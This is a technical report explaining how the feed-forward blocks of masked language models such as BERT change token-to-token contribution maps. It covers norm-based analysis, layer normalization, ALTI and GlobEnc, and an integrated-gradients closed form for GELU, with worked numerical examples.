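# How feed-forward blocks change context mixing in masked language models

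## What context mixing is, and how a block that sees one token can change it

Context mixing, also called contextualization, is the process by which a language model's vector for one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes in information from the other tokens in the text. In a transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and most later language models, only the attention mechanism moves information between tokens. Researchers who wanted to know which words influenced which therefore looked first at the attention weights, and many studies examined only those, as *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) notes.

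Each token's vector also passes through a feed-forward network. Because this network handles one token at a time, most analyses of context mixing left it out. In *Feed-Forward Blocks Control Contextualization in Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) included it and found that it changes how much each token counts in the result, especially for certain kinds of word pair. Their February 2023 preprint covers only masked language models. The revised version, published under another title at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, adds models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2.

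### Masked language models and subwords

A masked language model learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The best-known example is *BERT*. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it by picking 15% of the token positions in each text at random and having the model predict the original tokens there. They substituted a special mask token at 80% of the chosen positions and a random token at 10%, and left the original in place at the remaining 10%. They did not mask every chosen position because the mask token does not occur in the later training for particular tasks. A mask token carries no information about the word it hides, so the model has to predict that word from the context.

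Tokens are often smaller than words. BERT's tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries and splits rarer words into subwords. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Splitting words lets a small vocabulary cover text with millions of distinct words. It also means that some mixing between tokens joins the pieces of a single word. For example, "fortnight" enters BERT as "fort" and "##night", with a separate vector for each.

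### The six steps of a BERT layer

The standard small version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and gives every token a vector of 768 numbers. A layer takes the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a text with $n$ tokens and returns $n$ new ones. The layer's design comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) and has six steps.

The first step is attention. For token $i$, each of 12 parallel attention heads computes a weight for every token $j$ in the text:

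$$\alpha^{h}_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j}\left(\frac{q^{h}(x_i)\,k^{h}(x_j)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $q^h$ and $k^h$ are learned linear transformations, $d_h$ is the width of the head (64 in BERT-base), and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The heads then add up transformed versions of all the tokens' vectors, in proportion to those weights:

$$\operatorname{ATTN}(x_i; X) = \sum_{h}\sum_{j} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,(x_j W^{h}_{V} + b^{h}_{V})\,W^{h}_{O} + b_{O}$$

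This sum over $j$ is the only place in the layer where one token's vector enters the computation of another's.

Next, a residual connection adds the token's own original vector back in, giving $\operatorname{ATTN}(x_i; X) + x_i$. Layer normalization then rescales the result. For any vector $y$,

$$\operatorname{LN}(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $m(y)$ and $s(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $y$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. These three steps make up the attention block. Call its output $x'_i$.

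The fourth step is the feed-forward network:

$$\operatorname{FF}(x'_i) = g(x'_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ widens the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, the nonlinear function $g$ (GELU, in BERT) acts on each number, and $W_2$ narrows the result back to 768. This network is applied "to each position separately and identically", as Vaswani and colleagues put it. A second residual connection produces $\operatorname{FF}(x'_i) + x'_i$, and a second layer normalization, with its own $\gamma$ and $\beta$, gives the layer's output $y_i$. The feed-forward block consists of the network, this residual connection and this layer normalization.

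### Where the normalization sits

BERT normalizes after each residual sum, an arrangement known as Post-LN. The main alternative, Pre-LN, normalizes the input of each sublayer and leaves the sum alone:

| | Attention block | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN (BERT) | $x' = \operatorname{LN}(x + \operatorname{ATTN}(x))$ | $y = \operatorname{LN}(x' + \operatorname{FF}(x'))$ |
| Pre-LN (GPT-2) | $x' = x + \operatorname{ATTN}(\operatorname{LN}(x))$ | $y = x' + \operatorname{FF}(\operatorname{LN}(x'))$ |

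A Pre-LN model has one more normalization just before it makes its prediction. Pre-LN was adopted to make training more stable. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that a Post-LN transformer has large gradients near its output at the start of training. Large learning steps therefore make it unstable, so training has to begin with very small ones. Pre-LN models do not have this problem.

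The position of layer normalization determines what happens to a change that the feed-forward network makes to context mixing. BERT normalizes the feed-forward sum before the layer ends, which may weaken the change, whereas GPT-2 doesn't normalize it until the start of the next layer.

The difference also limits how far results on BERT apply to newer models, because BERT's design is old. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves Post-LN out of its analysis on the grounds that modern transformers have replaced it. ModernBERT, a masked language model introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), uses Pre-LN. It also adds a gate to the feed-forward network, in which one half of the widened vector passes through GELU and then multiplies the other half. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) uses the same architecture for a family of Icelandic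 models.

### The contribution map

Researchers study mixing using a table with one row and one column per token. Cell $(i, j)$ holds the size of input token $j$'s contribution to output token $i$. The diagonal cells show each token's contribution to its own output, and the other cells show the contributions from context. The papers call this table an attribution map or attention map, but this report calls it a contribution map.

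The simplest version of the table fills its cells with attention weights. But each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight contributes almost nothing if its vector is close to zero. Splitting the output vector into one part per input token, and entering the length of each part in the table, corrects for this.

A map of context mixing depends greatly on how many of the layer's steps it includes. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) computed what share of a token's new vector comes from other tokens. For BERT-base, the average was 97.1% based on attention weights alone. Using the lengths of the vectors that attention adds together lowered it to 85.2%, adding the residual connection lowered it to 22.3%, and adding layer normalization lowered it to 18.8%. The residual connection and the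 normalization each work on a single token's vector, as the feed-forward network does, yet including them changed the map. The study covered only the attention block and left the feed-forward network for later work. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* called leaving out the feed-forward network a crucial shortcoming of existing methods, since it contains most of an encoder's parameters.

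### How a network with one input can change the shares

A residual connection alters the balance by adding a large contribution from the token's own vector. The feed-forward network's effect is less obvious, because its only input is $x'_i$, so it cannot take anything from token $j$.

A feed-forward block can change context mixing without seeing token $j$ separately, because its input $x'_i$ already contains token $j$. The attention block outputs $x'_i$ as a sum of parts from all the tokens that attention drew on. These parts point in different directions, so anything that stretches some directions of the vector more than others will lengthen some parts and shorten others.

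A vector $(3, 2)$ might be the sum of $(3, 0)$ from token A and $(0, 2)$ from token B. The parts have lengths 3 and 2, so B's share of their combined length is 40%. A transformation that halves the first coordinate and triples the second turns the vector into $(1.5, 6)$. The parts now have lengths 1.5 and 6, so B's share rises to 80%. The transformation used only the summed vector, but it made B's part longer than A's. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example in their preprint of an output built from five tokens, in which the third has the longest part before the feed-forward network and the fifth has the longest after it.

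The example also shows the limits of the effect. Doubling both coordinates would have left the shares at 60 and 40, so only uneven stretching counts. And if B's part had been zero, no stretching could have made it longer; the network can reweight the tokens that attention has brought in, but it cannot add a new one. The split matters as well. Had the same vector $(3, 2)$ been the sum of two different parts, the output would still have been $(1.5, 6)$ while the shares would have moved differently. A change in the map therefore depends on the network and on the way the vector was divided, which is why the method of division needs as much scrutiny as the result. (A real feed-forward network also has a nonlinear function in the middle, and splitting its output takes an extra rule.)

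The ICLR 2024 version gives an example from BERT-base, with the input "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a mask token. In the twelfth and last layer, the feed-forward network increases the contribution of "Tokyo" to the vector at the masked position, where the model has to predict a country. The researchers chose this single sentence as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

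### The division of labour

The finding runs against a common account of the transformer, in which attention mixes tokens and the feed-forward network stores and retrieves knowledge. The account grew out of an imbalance in research. Attention received most of the study, but Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that it holds only a third of a typical layer's parameters. With vectors of width $d$, attention has four matrices of size $d \times d$, or $4d^2$ parameters, while the two matrices of the feed-forward network measure $d \times 4d$ and $4d \times d$, or $8d^2$ together. In BERT-base that is about 2.4 million against 4.7 million per layer. (The proportion varies in newer designs. By the widths that Warner and colleagues report, the feed-forward network has a little over half of a layer's parameters in the base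 version of ModernBERT and about two thirds in the large one.)

Geva and colleagues proposed that these parameters work as a memory. Without the bias terms, the feed-forward network is

$$\operatorname{FF}(x) = f(x K^{\top})\,V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key and the matching row of $V$ is a value. The input's match with each key sets a coefficient, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by these coefficients. To find out what activates the keys, the researchers took a 16-layer model that predicts text from left to right, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly shallow in layers 1 to 9, such as a shared last word, and had more to do with topic in layers 10 to 16. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that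 came next in the text in up to 3.5% of cases, against 0.0004% for a random guess.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to BERT-base. They gave the model sentences with a missing fact, such as the capital of Ireland, and searched the 3,072 intermediate values of each feed-forward network at the masked position for those that mattered most to the right answer. They found about four such "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen only for their high activity had almost no effect.

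These experiments are good evidence that feed-forward networks help supply facts. They do not test whether the networks leave the mix of tokens unchanged, and the memory formula gives no reason to expect this. A key's match with the input is the sum of its matches with the parts that came from each token. One key that Geva and colleagues describe responds to military text ending in "base" or "bases", a pattern that takes more than one word to establish. When such a key is active, the network looks up a memory and, in the same operation, responds more strongly to the parts from some tokens than to the parts from others.

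Recent papers still use this account. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026) opens with it, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) builds a stronger form of it into a method whose contribution table for the feed-forward network has zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The zeros describe the wiring correctly, since no other position's vector enters the network. But chaining such a table onto the one for attention can only scale whole rows, which leaves the ranking of tokens within each row unchanged. The assumption that the feed-forward network preserves this ranking is in dispute.

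Other recent work suggests that attention contributes to memorization and that feed-forward networks help combine information from different tokens. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found feed-forward networks largely responsible for memorization, but standard transformers still memorized more than versions with random attention patterns. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how language models assemble words from subwords by copying internal vectors from one run into another. For pairs of words with the same first piece and a different second one, copying the first layer's attention output closed 1% of the gap between failed and successful assembly, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention had delivered the first piece in both cases, and the feed-forward network combined it with the second.

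The reasoning so far does not establish how much the shares change in a trained masked language model. That has to be measured layer by layer, along with whether the change favours related words, such as the two halves of "fortnight", or falls on pairs at random. The measurement also has to include the residual connection and the normalization, because a change that those steps undo never reaches the next layer. The shares depend on how the vector is divided, so a result for BERT on one set of texts needs checking against other models, texts and ways of assigning credit.

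## Building the contribution map up to the feed-forward network

To see what the feed-forward network changes, one first needs a contribution map of everything that happens before it. In a BERT layer that means attention, the first residual connection and the first layer normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues built this map over two studies, in 2020 and 2021, with a method they call norm-based analysis. The method writes a token's output vector as a sum with one term per input token, and takes the length (the norm) of each term as the size of that token's contribution:

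$$y_i = \sum_j F_i(x_j) + b, \qquad \text{cell } (i,j) = \lVert F_i(x_j) \rVert$$

The term $F_i(x_j)$ is token $j$'s contribution vector. The vector $b$ is the part that comes from the layer's learned biases and is not attributed to any token. Each component of the layer requires its own method for finding $F_i$.

### Attention weights and value vectors

The simplest map, with attention weights summed or averaged over the 12 heads, ignores the length of the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rearranged the attention formula to make those vectors explicit. For head $h$, the vector is

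$$f^h(x) = (x W^h_V + b^h_V)\,W^h_O$$

The part in brackets is the token's value vector, and $W^h_O$ brings it back to the full width of 768 numbers. Apart from the final bias $b_O$, attention's output is then a sum over tokens:

$$\operatorname{ATTN}(x_i; X) = \sum_j a_{i \leftarrow j}, \qquad a_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}\, f^h(x_j)$$

This is exact because it only changes the order in which the terms are added. Each cell of the new map contains $\lVert a_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$.

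Within a single head, this length is the attention weight times the length of $f^h(x_j)$, so the two maps differ only as far as the lengths of $f^h(x_j)$ vary. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, their standard deviation was 22% of their mean, which is a moderate spread. For some tokens, however, the length tended to be smaller when the attention weight was larger. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input, −0.34 for the token that opens the input, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

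Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that many heads give the separator very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions of masked tokens. This is because the heads that weight the separator heavily also tend to give it a short vector, so it adds little to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for Clark's suggestion that a head attends to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. A map of raw weights would show the separator as one of the most influential tokens in the passage.

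They also tested the lengths against a reference set of word alignments, using a transformer that translates German into English. They matched each English word with the German word that had the largest attention weight, and then with the one that had the largest vector length. The matches based on length agreed better with the reference alignments. This doesn't validate the BERT maps directly, because translation attention links two sentences and BERT's links tokens within one text, but it does show that the lengths hold information that the weights lack.

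Attention weights are never negative, so summing them over heads can only increase a token's total, whereas the vectors from different heads can point in opposite directions and cancel before the length of $a_{i \leftarrow j}$ is measured.

The 2020 and 2021 studies include the bias $b^h_V$ in each token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) move it into $b$ in *Feed-Forward Blocks Analyzing in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, the revised version of their feed-forward study. This changes the individual contribution vectors but not the output, because each head's weights sum to 1 and the bias therefore adds the same total whatever the weights are.

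### The residual connection

The original vector that the residual connection adds to attention's output counts entirely as token $i$'s own contribution:

$$r_{i \leftarrow j} = \begin{cases} a_{i \leftarrow j} & j \neq i \\ a_{i \leftarrow i} + x_i & j = i \end{cases}$$

Only the diagonal of the map changes.

When Abnar and Zuidema proposed an older method, attention rollout, in 2020, they assumed that attention and the residual connection each contribute half of the output. In BERT-base, this assumption attributes 48.6% of a token's new vector to other tokens on average, more than twice the 22.3% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. The estimate is too high because attention's output vector is much shorter than the vector that the residual connection adds.

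They found two reasons for this. The first is that the transformation inside attention shrinks its input. To estimate by how much, they assumed that all heads use the same weights, which lets the 12 functions $f^h$ merge into one. If $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the merged transformation (the factors by which it stretches $d$ perpendicular directions), a random vector changes in length by a factor of about

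$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The factor averages 0.88 over the layers of BERT-base. The second reason, already seen with the separator, is that much of the attention weight goes to short vectors. Shrinkage does not occur in every model. In the two-layer BERT-tiny, the factor is 1.86, and other tokens account for 37.8% of the result.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization looks harder to split, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. But the layer computes this number only once per token. It then divides the entire vector by it, which is the same as dividing every part by it. Subtracting the mean causes no trouble either, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Writing $r_i$ for the full vector that enters the normalization, Kobayashi and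 colleagues obtained

$$\operatorname{LN}(r_i) = \sum_j c_{i \leftarrow j} + b, \qquad c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{r_{i \leftarrow j} - m(r_{i \leftarrow j})}{s(r_i)} \odot \gamma$$

where $b$ again holds the biases, now including $\beta$. The numerator uses each part's own mean, while the denominator is the same for all parts.

Within a row of the map, layer normalization can change the tokens' shares through the means and through $\gamma$, but not through the standard deviation. For example, suppose the vector $(4, 2, 0)$ is the sum of $(4, 0, 2)$ from token A and $(0, 2, -2)$ from token B. The parts have lengths 4.47 and 2.83, which gives A 61% of the total. Subtracting each part's mean (2 for A and 0 for B) leaves $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(0, 2, -2)$, which are equally long, so A's share falls to 50%. Dividing both by the shared standard deviation, about 1.63, doesn't affect the shares. If $\gamma$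 is $(1, 1, 0.5)$, it halves the last entry of each part. This shortens only B's part, because A's last entry is 0, and A's share rises to 56%.

The parts and the biases add up exactly to the real output. The contribution map describes only the computation that took place, so it does not predict what would happen without a token. If token B were missing, the standard deviation would change, and so would A's part. Attention has the same limitation, since the softmax would redistribute B's weight among the remaining tokens.

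The vectors $c_{i \leftarrow j}$, together with the biases, make up $x'_i$, the input to the feed-forward network.

### What vector length hides

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced length as a measure of each token's contribution in 2020, on the grounds that a longer vector has more effect on a sum. It works well if the contribution vectors point in roughly the same direction, but badly if they oppose each other. Suppose three tokens contribute $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first two cancel, so the output equals the third token's vector, but measuring by length assigns 43% of the contribution to each of the first two tokens and 14% to the third.

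The percentages from the 2021 study avoid some of this problem. To compute the share that comes from context, Kobayashi and colleagues first added up the contribution vectors of all the other tokens and then took the length of the result:

$$\text{share from context} = \frac{\bigl\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} c_{i \leftarrow j} \bigr\rVert}{\bigl\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} c_{i \leftarrow j} \bigr\rVert + \lVert c_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

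The 18.8% context share reported for the complete attention block is measured after the context vectors are summed, so vectors that oppose each other cancel. They do not cancel in the map, where each cell is measured separately. Adding up the map's cells would therefore give context a share at least as large, and usually larger.

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) compared the directions of vectors in BERT on 500 sentences from film reviews. The output vectors of the attention blocks lie close to a single line. The contribution vectors that add up to them are spread over many directions, and in the first layers almost evenly over all of them, which makes length a less reliable measure of contribution.

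Their second objection concerns outlier dimensions, the few coordinates in which a model's vectors have far larger values than elsewhere. Ordinary length squares every coordinate, so these few can dominate it. In a vector with one entry of 10 and 767 entries of 0.3, the large entry accounts for 59% of the squared length but 4% of the sum of absolute values.

Ferrando and colleagues therefore replaced length with closeness to the output. Their method, ALTI, measures distance by adding up absolute differences, written $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$, and gives token $j$ a contribution proportional to

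$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert x'_i \rVert_1 - \lVert x'_i - c_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1\bigr)$$

In the three-token example, this rule correctly gives the third token all the credit. But it gives no credit to a vector that points in exactly the same direction as the output and is at least twice as long, even though that vector may be the main reason for the output's direction.

The choice of measure matters in practice. Ferrando and colleagues removed the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far BERT's predicted probability fell on the film reviews. Closeness scored 0.30 and length 0.134, even when closeness used ordinary squared distance instead of absolute differences, so that outlier dimensions counted as much as before. A change in a map of lengths is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially in the early layers.

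### How much each step changes the map

In the February 2023 preprint of the feed-forward study, Kobayashi and colleagues compared the successive maps in BERT-base. They ranked all the cells of each map by size and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after including each component. A correlation of 1 means the order of the cells stayed the same. They averaged the correlations over the layers.

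| Map | Cell $(i, j)$ | Correlation with the map above |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | $\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j}$ | |
| With value vectors | $\lVert a_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ | 0.48 |
| With the residual connection | $\lVert r_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ | 0.41 |
| With layer normalization | $\lVert c_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ | 0.91 |

The 0.48 is mainly evidence against using raw attention weights. Both maps in that comparison describe only the attention mechanism, yet their rankings differ substantially. An analysis based on raw weights therefore misrepresents attention itself, in addition to leaving out the layer's other components.

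The 0.41 is harder to interpret. The residual connection changes only the diagonal cells, and in a text of 122 tokens, the average for the Wikipedia passages, those are 122 cells out of 14,884. Even if all of them moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, the correlation would still be 0.95. This suggests that Kobayashi and colleagues rescaled the maps before comparing them, although they don't mention doing so for this comparison in the preprint. In another part of the study, they rescaled the maps so that each column summed to 1. If they did the same here, the large new values on the diagonal would shrink the other cells in their columns by different amounts, which would change the ranking. The 0.41 would then reflect how much larger a token's own contribution has become. The residual connection leaves the contribution vectors of the context tokens unchanged, so the 0.41 can't reflect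 a change in them.

Rescaling would also affect the 0.48, so we should be somewhat cautious about its exact value. The separator results from 2020 don't depend on rescaling and support the same conclusion about raw weights.

Layer normalization, at 0.91, barely disturbs the order. It can still change the proportions, which a rank correlation doesn't register.

### Where ALTI and GlobEnc stopped

Two methods from 2022 compute one of these maps per layer and multiply the maps together, as attention rollout does, to estimate how much each input token contributes to a vector in the last layer. Neither accounts for the feed-forward network's effect on these contributions.

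ALTI covers only the attention block. Ferrando and colleagues give no reason for stopping there, but they tried adding the second layer normalization, which follows the feed-forward network, and found its influence negligible.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) describe *GlobEnc* as covering the whole encoder layer, and it does include both residual connections and both layer normalizations. They found the second normalization essential, since maps with only the first agreed much less with a gradient-based measure of token importance. They attributed this to the learned weights $\gamma$, whose most extreme values in one normalization tend to be opposite to those in the other. GlobEnc's disagreement with ALTI may come from how each method measures size. GlobEnc uses ordinary length, which a few extreme coordinates can dominate, while ALTI's sum of absolute differences gives them less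 influence.

Modarressi and colleagues do explain why they left the feed-forward network out. Its activation function is nonlinear: applied to a sum, it does not return the sum of what it returns for each part. The rule that splits layer normalization therefore has no counterpart here. They kept only the part of the signal that travels around the network through the second residual connection, and approximated each token's contribution to the layer's output as

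$$\frac{c_{i \leftarrow j} - m(c_{i \leftarrow j})}{s\bigl(x'_i + \operatorname{FF}(x'_i)\bigr)} \odot \gamma$$

with the $\gamma$ of the second normalization. They note that the network keeps some influence, because its output enters the standard deviation in the denominator. But that number is the same for every token $j$ in the row, so it leaves each token's share unchanged. Even the most inclusive of these maps thus has no way to register the feed-forward network strengthening one context token relative to another.

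## Carrying each token's contribution through the nonlinearity

Most of the feed-forward network is easy to split, because multiplying a sum by $W_1$ or $W_2$ gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up the products. The difficulty is the activation function $g$ between the two matrices, which acts separately on each of the 3,072 intermediate values, or neurons. In general,

$$g(a + b) \neq g(a) + g(b)$$

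The simplest activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from token A and −1 from token B. ReLU leaves their sum, 2, unchanged. Applied to each number separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. BERT's smoother function, GELU, has the same problem. It turns 2 into 1.95, but its values for 3 and −1 add up to 2.84. Applying the function to each token's part separately therefore gives contributions that generally don't add up to the neuron's actual output.

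An analysis that includes the feed-forward network needs a rule for dividing $g(a+b)$ between $a$ and $b$. Kobayashi and colleagues used integrated gradients in both versions of their study.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients (IG) to explain a network's prediction by crediting its inputs. Multiplying each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that input, can miss an input's contribution because the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the actual input. In their example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \operatorname{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ would get no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

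IG averages the gradient over a whole path instead. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $\bar{u}$, which represents the absence of the inputs, to the actual input $u$:

$$\operatorname{IG}_k(u) = (u_k - \bar{u}_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(\bar{u} + \alpha (u - \bar{u})\bigr)}{\partial u_k}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a credit of 1, the full change in the output.

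This agreement always holds. The credits add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_k \operatorname{IG}_k(u) = F(u) - F(\bar{u})$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a credit their meaning.

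Kobayashi and colleagues applied IG to the activation function alone. The inputs are the numbers that the tokens contribute to one neuron, and the baseline sets all of them to zero. GELU is 0 at 0, so the baseline term vanishes and the credits add up exactly to the neuron's output. They chose IG for this property because the earlier steps of norm-based analysis also split each vector without a remainder.

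The layer's biases also reach the neuron. In the ICLR 2024 version, the researchers treat them as one more contributor alongside the tokens. This contributor combines the feed-forward network's first bias, $b_1$, with the attention block's biases after they pass through $W_1$. Its credit goes into the bias vector and does not appear in the contribution map.

### The closed form

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the integral numerically. They note that IG requires several backward passes through the function, and that their analysis would take a long time to run on models with billions of parameters. But the integral has a simple exact solution for an activation function.

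For one neuron, let $x_j$ be the number that comes from token $j$, $x_b$ the number that comes from the biases, and $s$ the sum of them all. The output depends only on this sum, so its derivative with respect to every $x_j$ is the same, namely $g'$ at the current sum. Along the straight path from zero, the sum at point $\alpha$ is $\alpha s$. The credit of token $j$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{IG}_j = x_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = x_j\, \frac{g(s) - g(0)}{s} = x_j\, \frac{g(s)}{s}$$

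The neuron's output is divided in proportion to what each contributor put in. For GELU the formula becomes simpler still, because the function's definition is

$$\operatorname{GELU}(s) = s\,\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi(s)$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal random number is below $s$. The factor $g(s)/s$ is then just $\Phi(s)$, and token $j$ receives $x_j\,\Phi(s)$. (At $s = 0$, where the fraction is undefined, the integral gives $g'(0) = 0.5$, which is also $\Phi(0)$.)

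A neuron thus passes on the same fraction of every contributor's part. The fraction is 98% if the parts sum to 2, half if they sum to 0, and 16% if they sum to −1. For the whole network, write $\Phi(s_i)$ for the 3,072 fractions that belong to output token $i$. Token $j$'s contribution vector after the feed-forward network is

$$c_{i \leftarrow j}\, M_i, \qquad M_i = W_1 \operatorname{diag}\bigl(\Phi(s_i)\bigr)\, W_2$$

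For each output token $i$, the feed-forward network acts on all contribution vectors as one linear map, the $768 \times 768$ matrix $M_i$, which is the same for every input token $j$. This reduces the computation, since the forward pass already provides the fractions and no integration is necessary. Applying the two matrices to every token's contribution still takes time that grows with the square of the text's length.

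The closed form also shows how the network can change a row of the contribution map. Two contribution vectors that point in the same or exactly opposite directions keep the ratio of their lengths, because a linear map scales both by the same factor. In general, the ratio between two tokens' lengths can change by a factor of at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest singular values of $M_i$. Since the fractions depend on the summed input at position $i$, the network can raise the contribution for a pair of words in one sentence and lower it for the same pair in another.

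Norm-based analysis already treats the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as fixed numbers, although both depend on the tokens. The formula extends this treatment to the activation function. For GELU, IG amounts to holding $\Phi(s)$ fixed and splitting $s$ among the tokens. The resulting map, like those of the attention block, therefore does not show what would happen if a token were removed.

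Parts that cancel each other still add to the measured lengths, as they did before the network. If A contributes 10 to a neuron and B contributes −10, the neuron outputs 0, but its fraction is one half, so $W_2$ receives 5 from A and −5 from B.

### A worked example

A network with four-number vectors and two neurons is small enough to calculate by hand. Let the activation function be ReLU, leave out the biases, and let the input be the sum of two contribution vectors:

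$$A = (3, -3, 0, 0), \qquad B = (0, 0, 2, -2)$$

Their lengths are 4.24 and 2.83, so A has 60% of the total and B has 40%.

Each neuron has a column of $W_1$, which determines what it reads, and a row of $W_2$, which determines what it writes:

| | Reads | Writes | Receives from A | Receives from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0, 0)$ | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0, 0)$ | 3 | 0 |
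| Neuron 2 | $(0, 0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(0, 0, 2, -2)$ | 0 | 2 |

Both sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone and the fraction $g(s)/s$ is 1 for each neuron. Neuron 1 multiplies what it writes by 3 and neuron 2 multiplies what it writes by 2. The contribution vectors after the network are

$$A \rightarrow (1.5, -1.5, 0, 0), \qquad B \rightarrow (0, 0, 4, -4)$$

with lengths of 2.12 and 5.66. A's share has fallen from 60% to 27% and B's has risen from 40% to 73%. The network halved everything in A's direction and doubled everything in B's. With GELU in place of ReLU, the fractions would be 0.999 and 0.977 and the shares 28% and 72%.

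This result hardly depends on the rule for dividing credit, because each neuron receives input from only one token. The rules give different results at neurons that receive input from several tokens, and in BERT any token that attention has drawn on can contribute to all 3,072 neurons.

### No credit for switching a neuron on

Suppose a GELU neuron receives 10 from token A, 1 from token B and −10.5 from the biases. The sum is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.69, so A's part after the activation is 6.9 and B's is 0.7. Without B's 1, and with everything else unchanged, the sum drops to −0.5, the fraction to 0.31 and A's part to 3.1.

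Token B's small input more than doubled the amount of A's input that got through, and IG attributes the entire increase to A. In general, a token affects a neuron's output both by adding its own input and by changing the fraction of every token's input that gets through. The closed form has a separate term only for the first effect.

The rule divides a neuron's output in proportion to what each token put in, even when the neuron responds to a combination. A neuron might become active only if "fort" and "##night" are both present. If "##night" put in three times as much as "fort", it would get three times the credit, even though the neuron needs both pieces equally. When the feed-forward network strengthens a word pair in the contribution map, the map shows that the network stretched the direction in which one word's contribution pointed, but not which word caused the stretching.

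### Biases and the choice of baseline

With a zero baseline, the path starts from a neuron that receives nothing at all, not even its biases. One could object that a network without any tokens would still have its biases, and that the baseline should therefore keep them. The path would then start at $x_b$ instead of 0, and token $j$ would receive

$$x_j\, \frac{g(s) - g(x_b)}{s - x_b}$$

The two baselines can give very different results. Take two ReLU neurons that write equally long vectors in perpendicular directions. The first receives 11 from token A and −10 from its bias, and the second receives 1 from token B and has no bias. Each has an output of 1. With the zero baseline, A's part is 11 and B's is 1, so A gets 92% of the total in the map. The remaining −10 is assigned to the bias vector, which the map leaves out. With the biases in the baseline, each token's part is 1 and the shares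 are equal.

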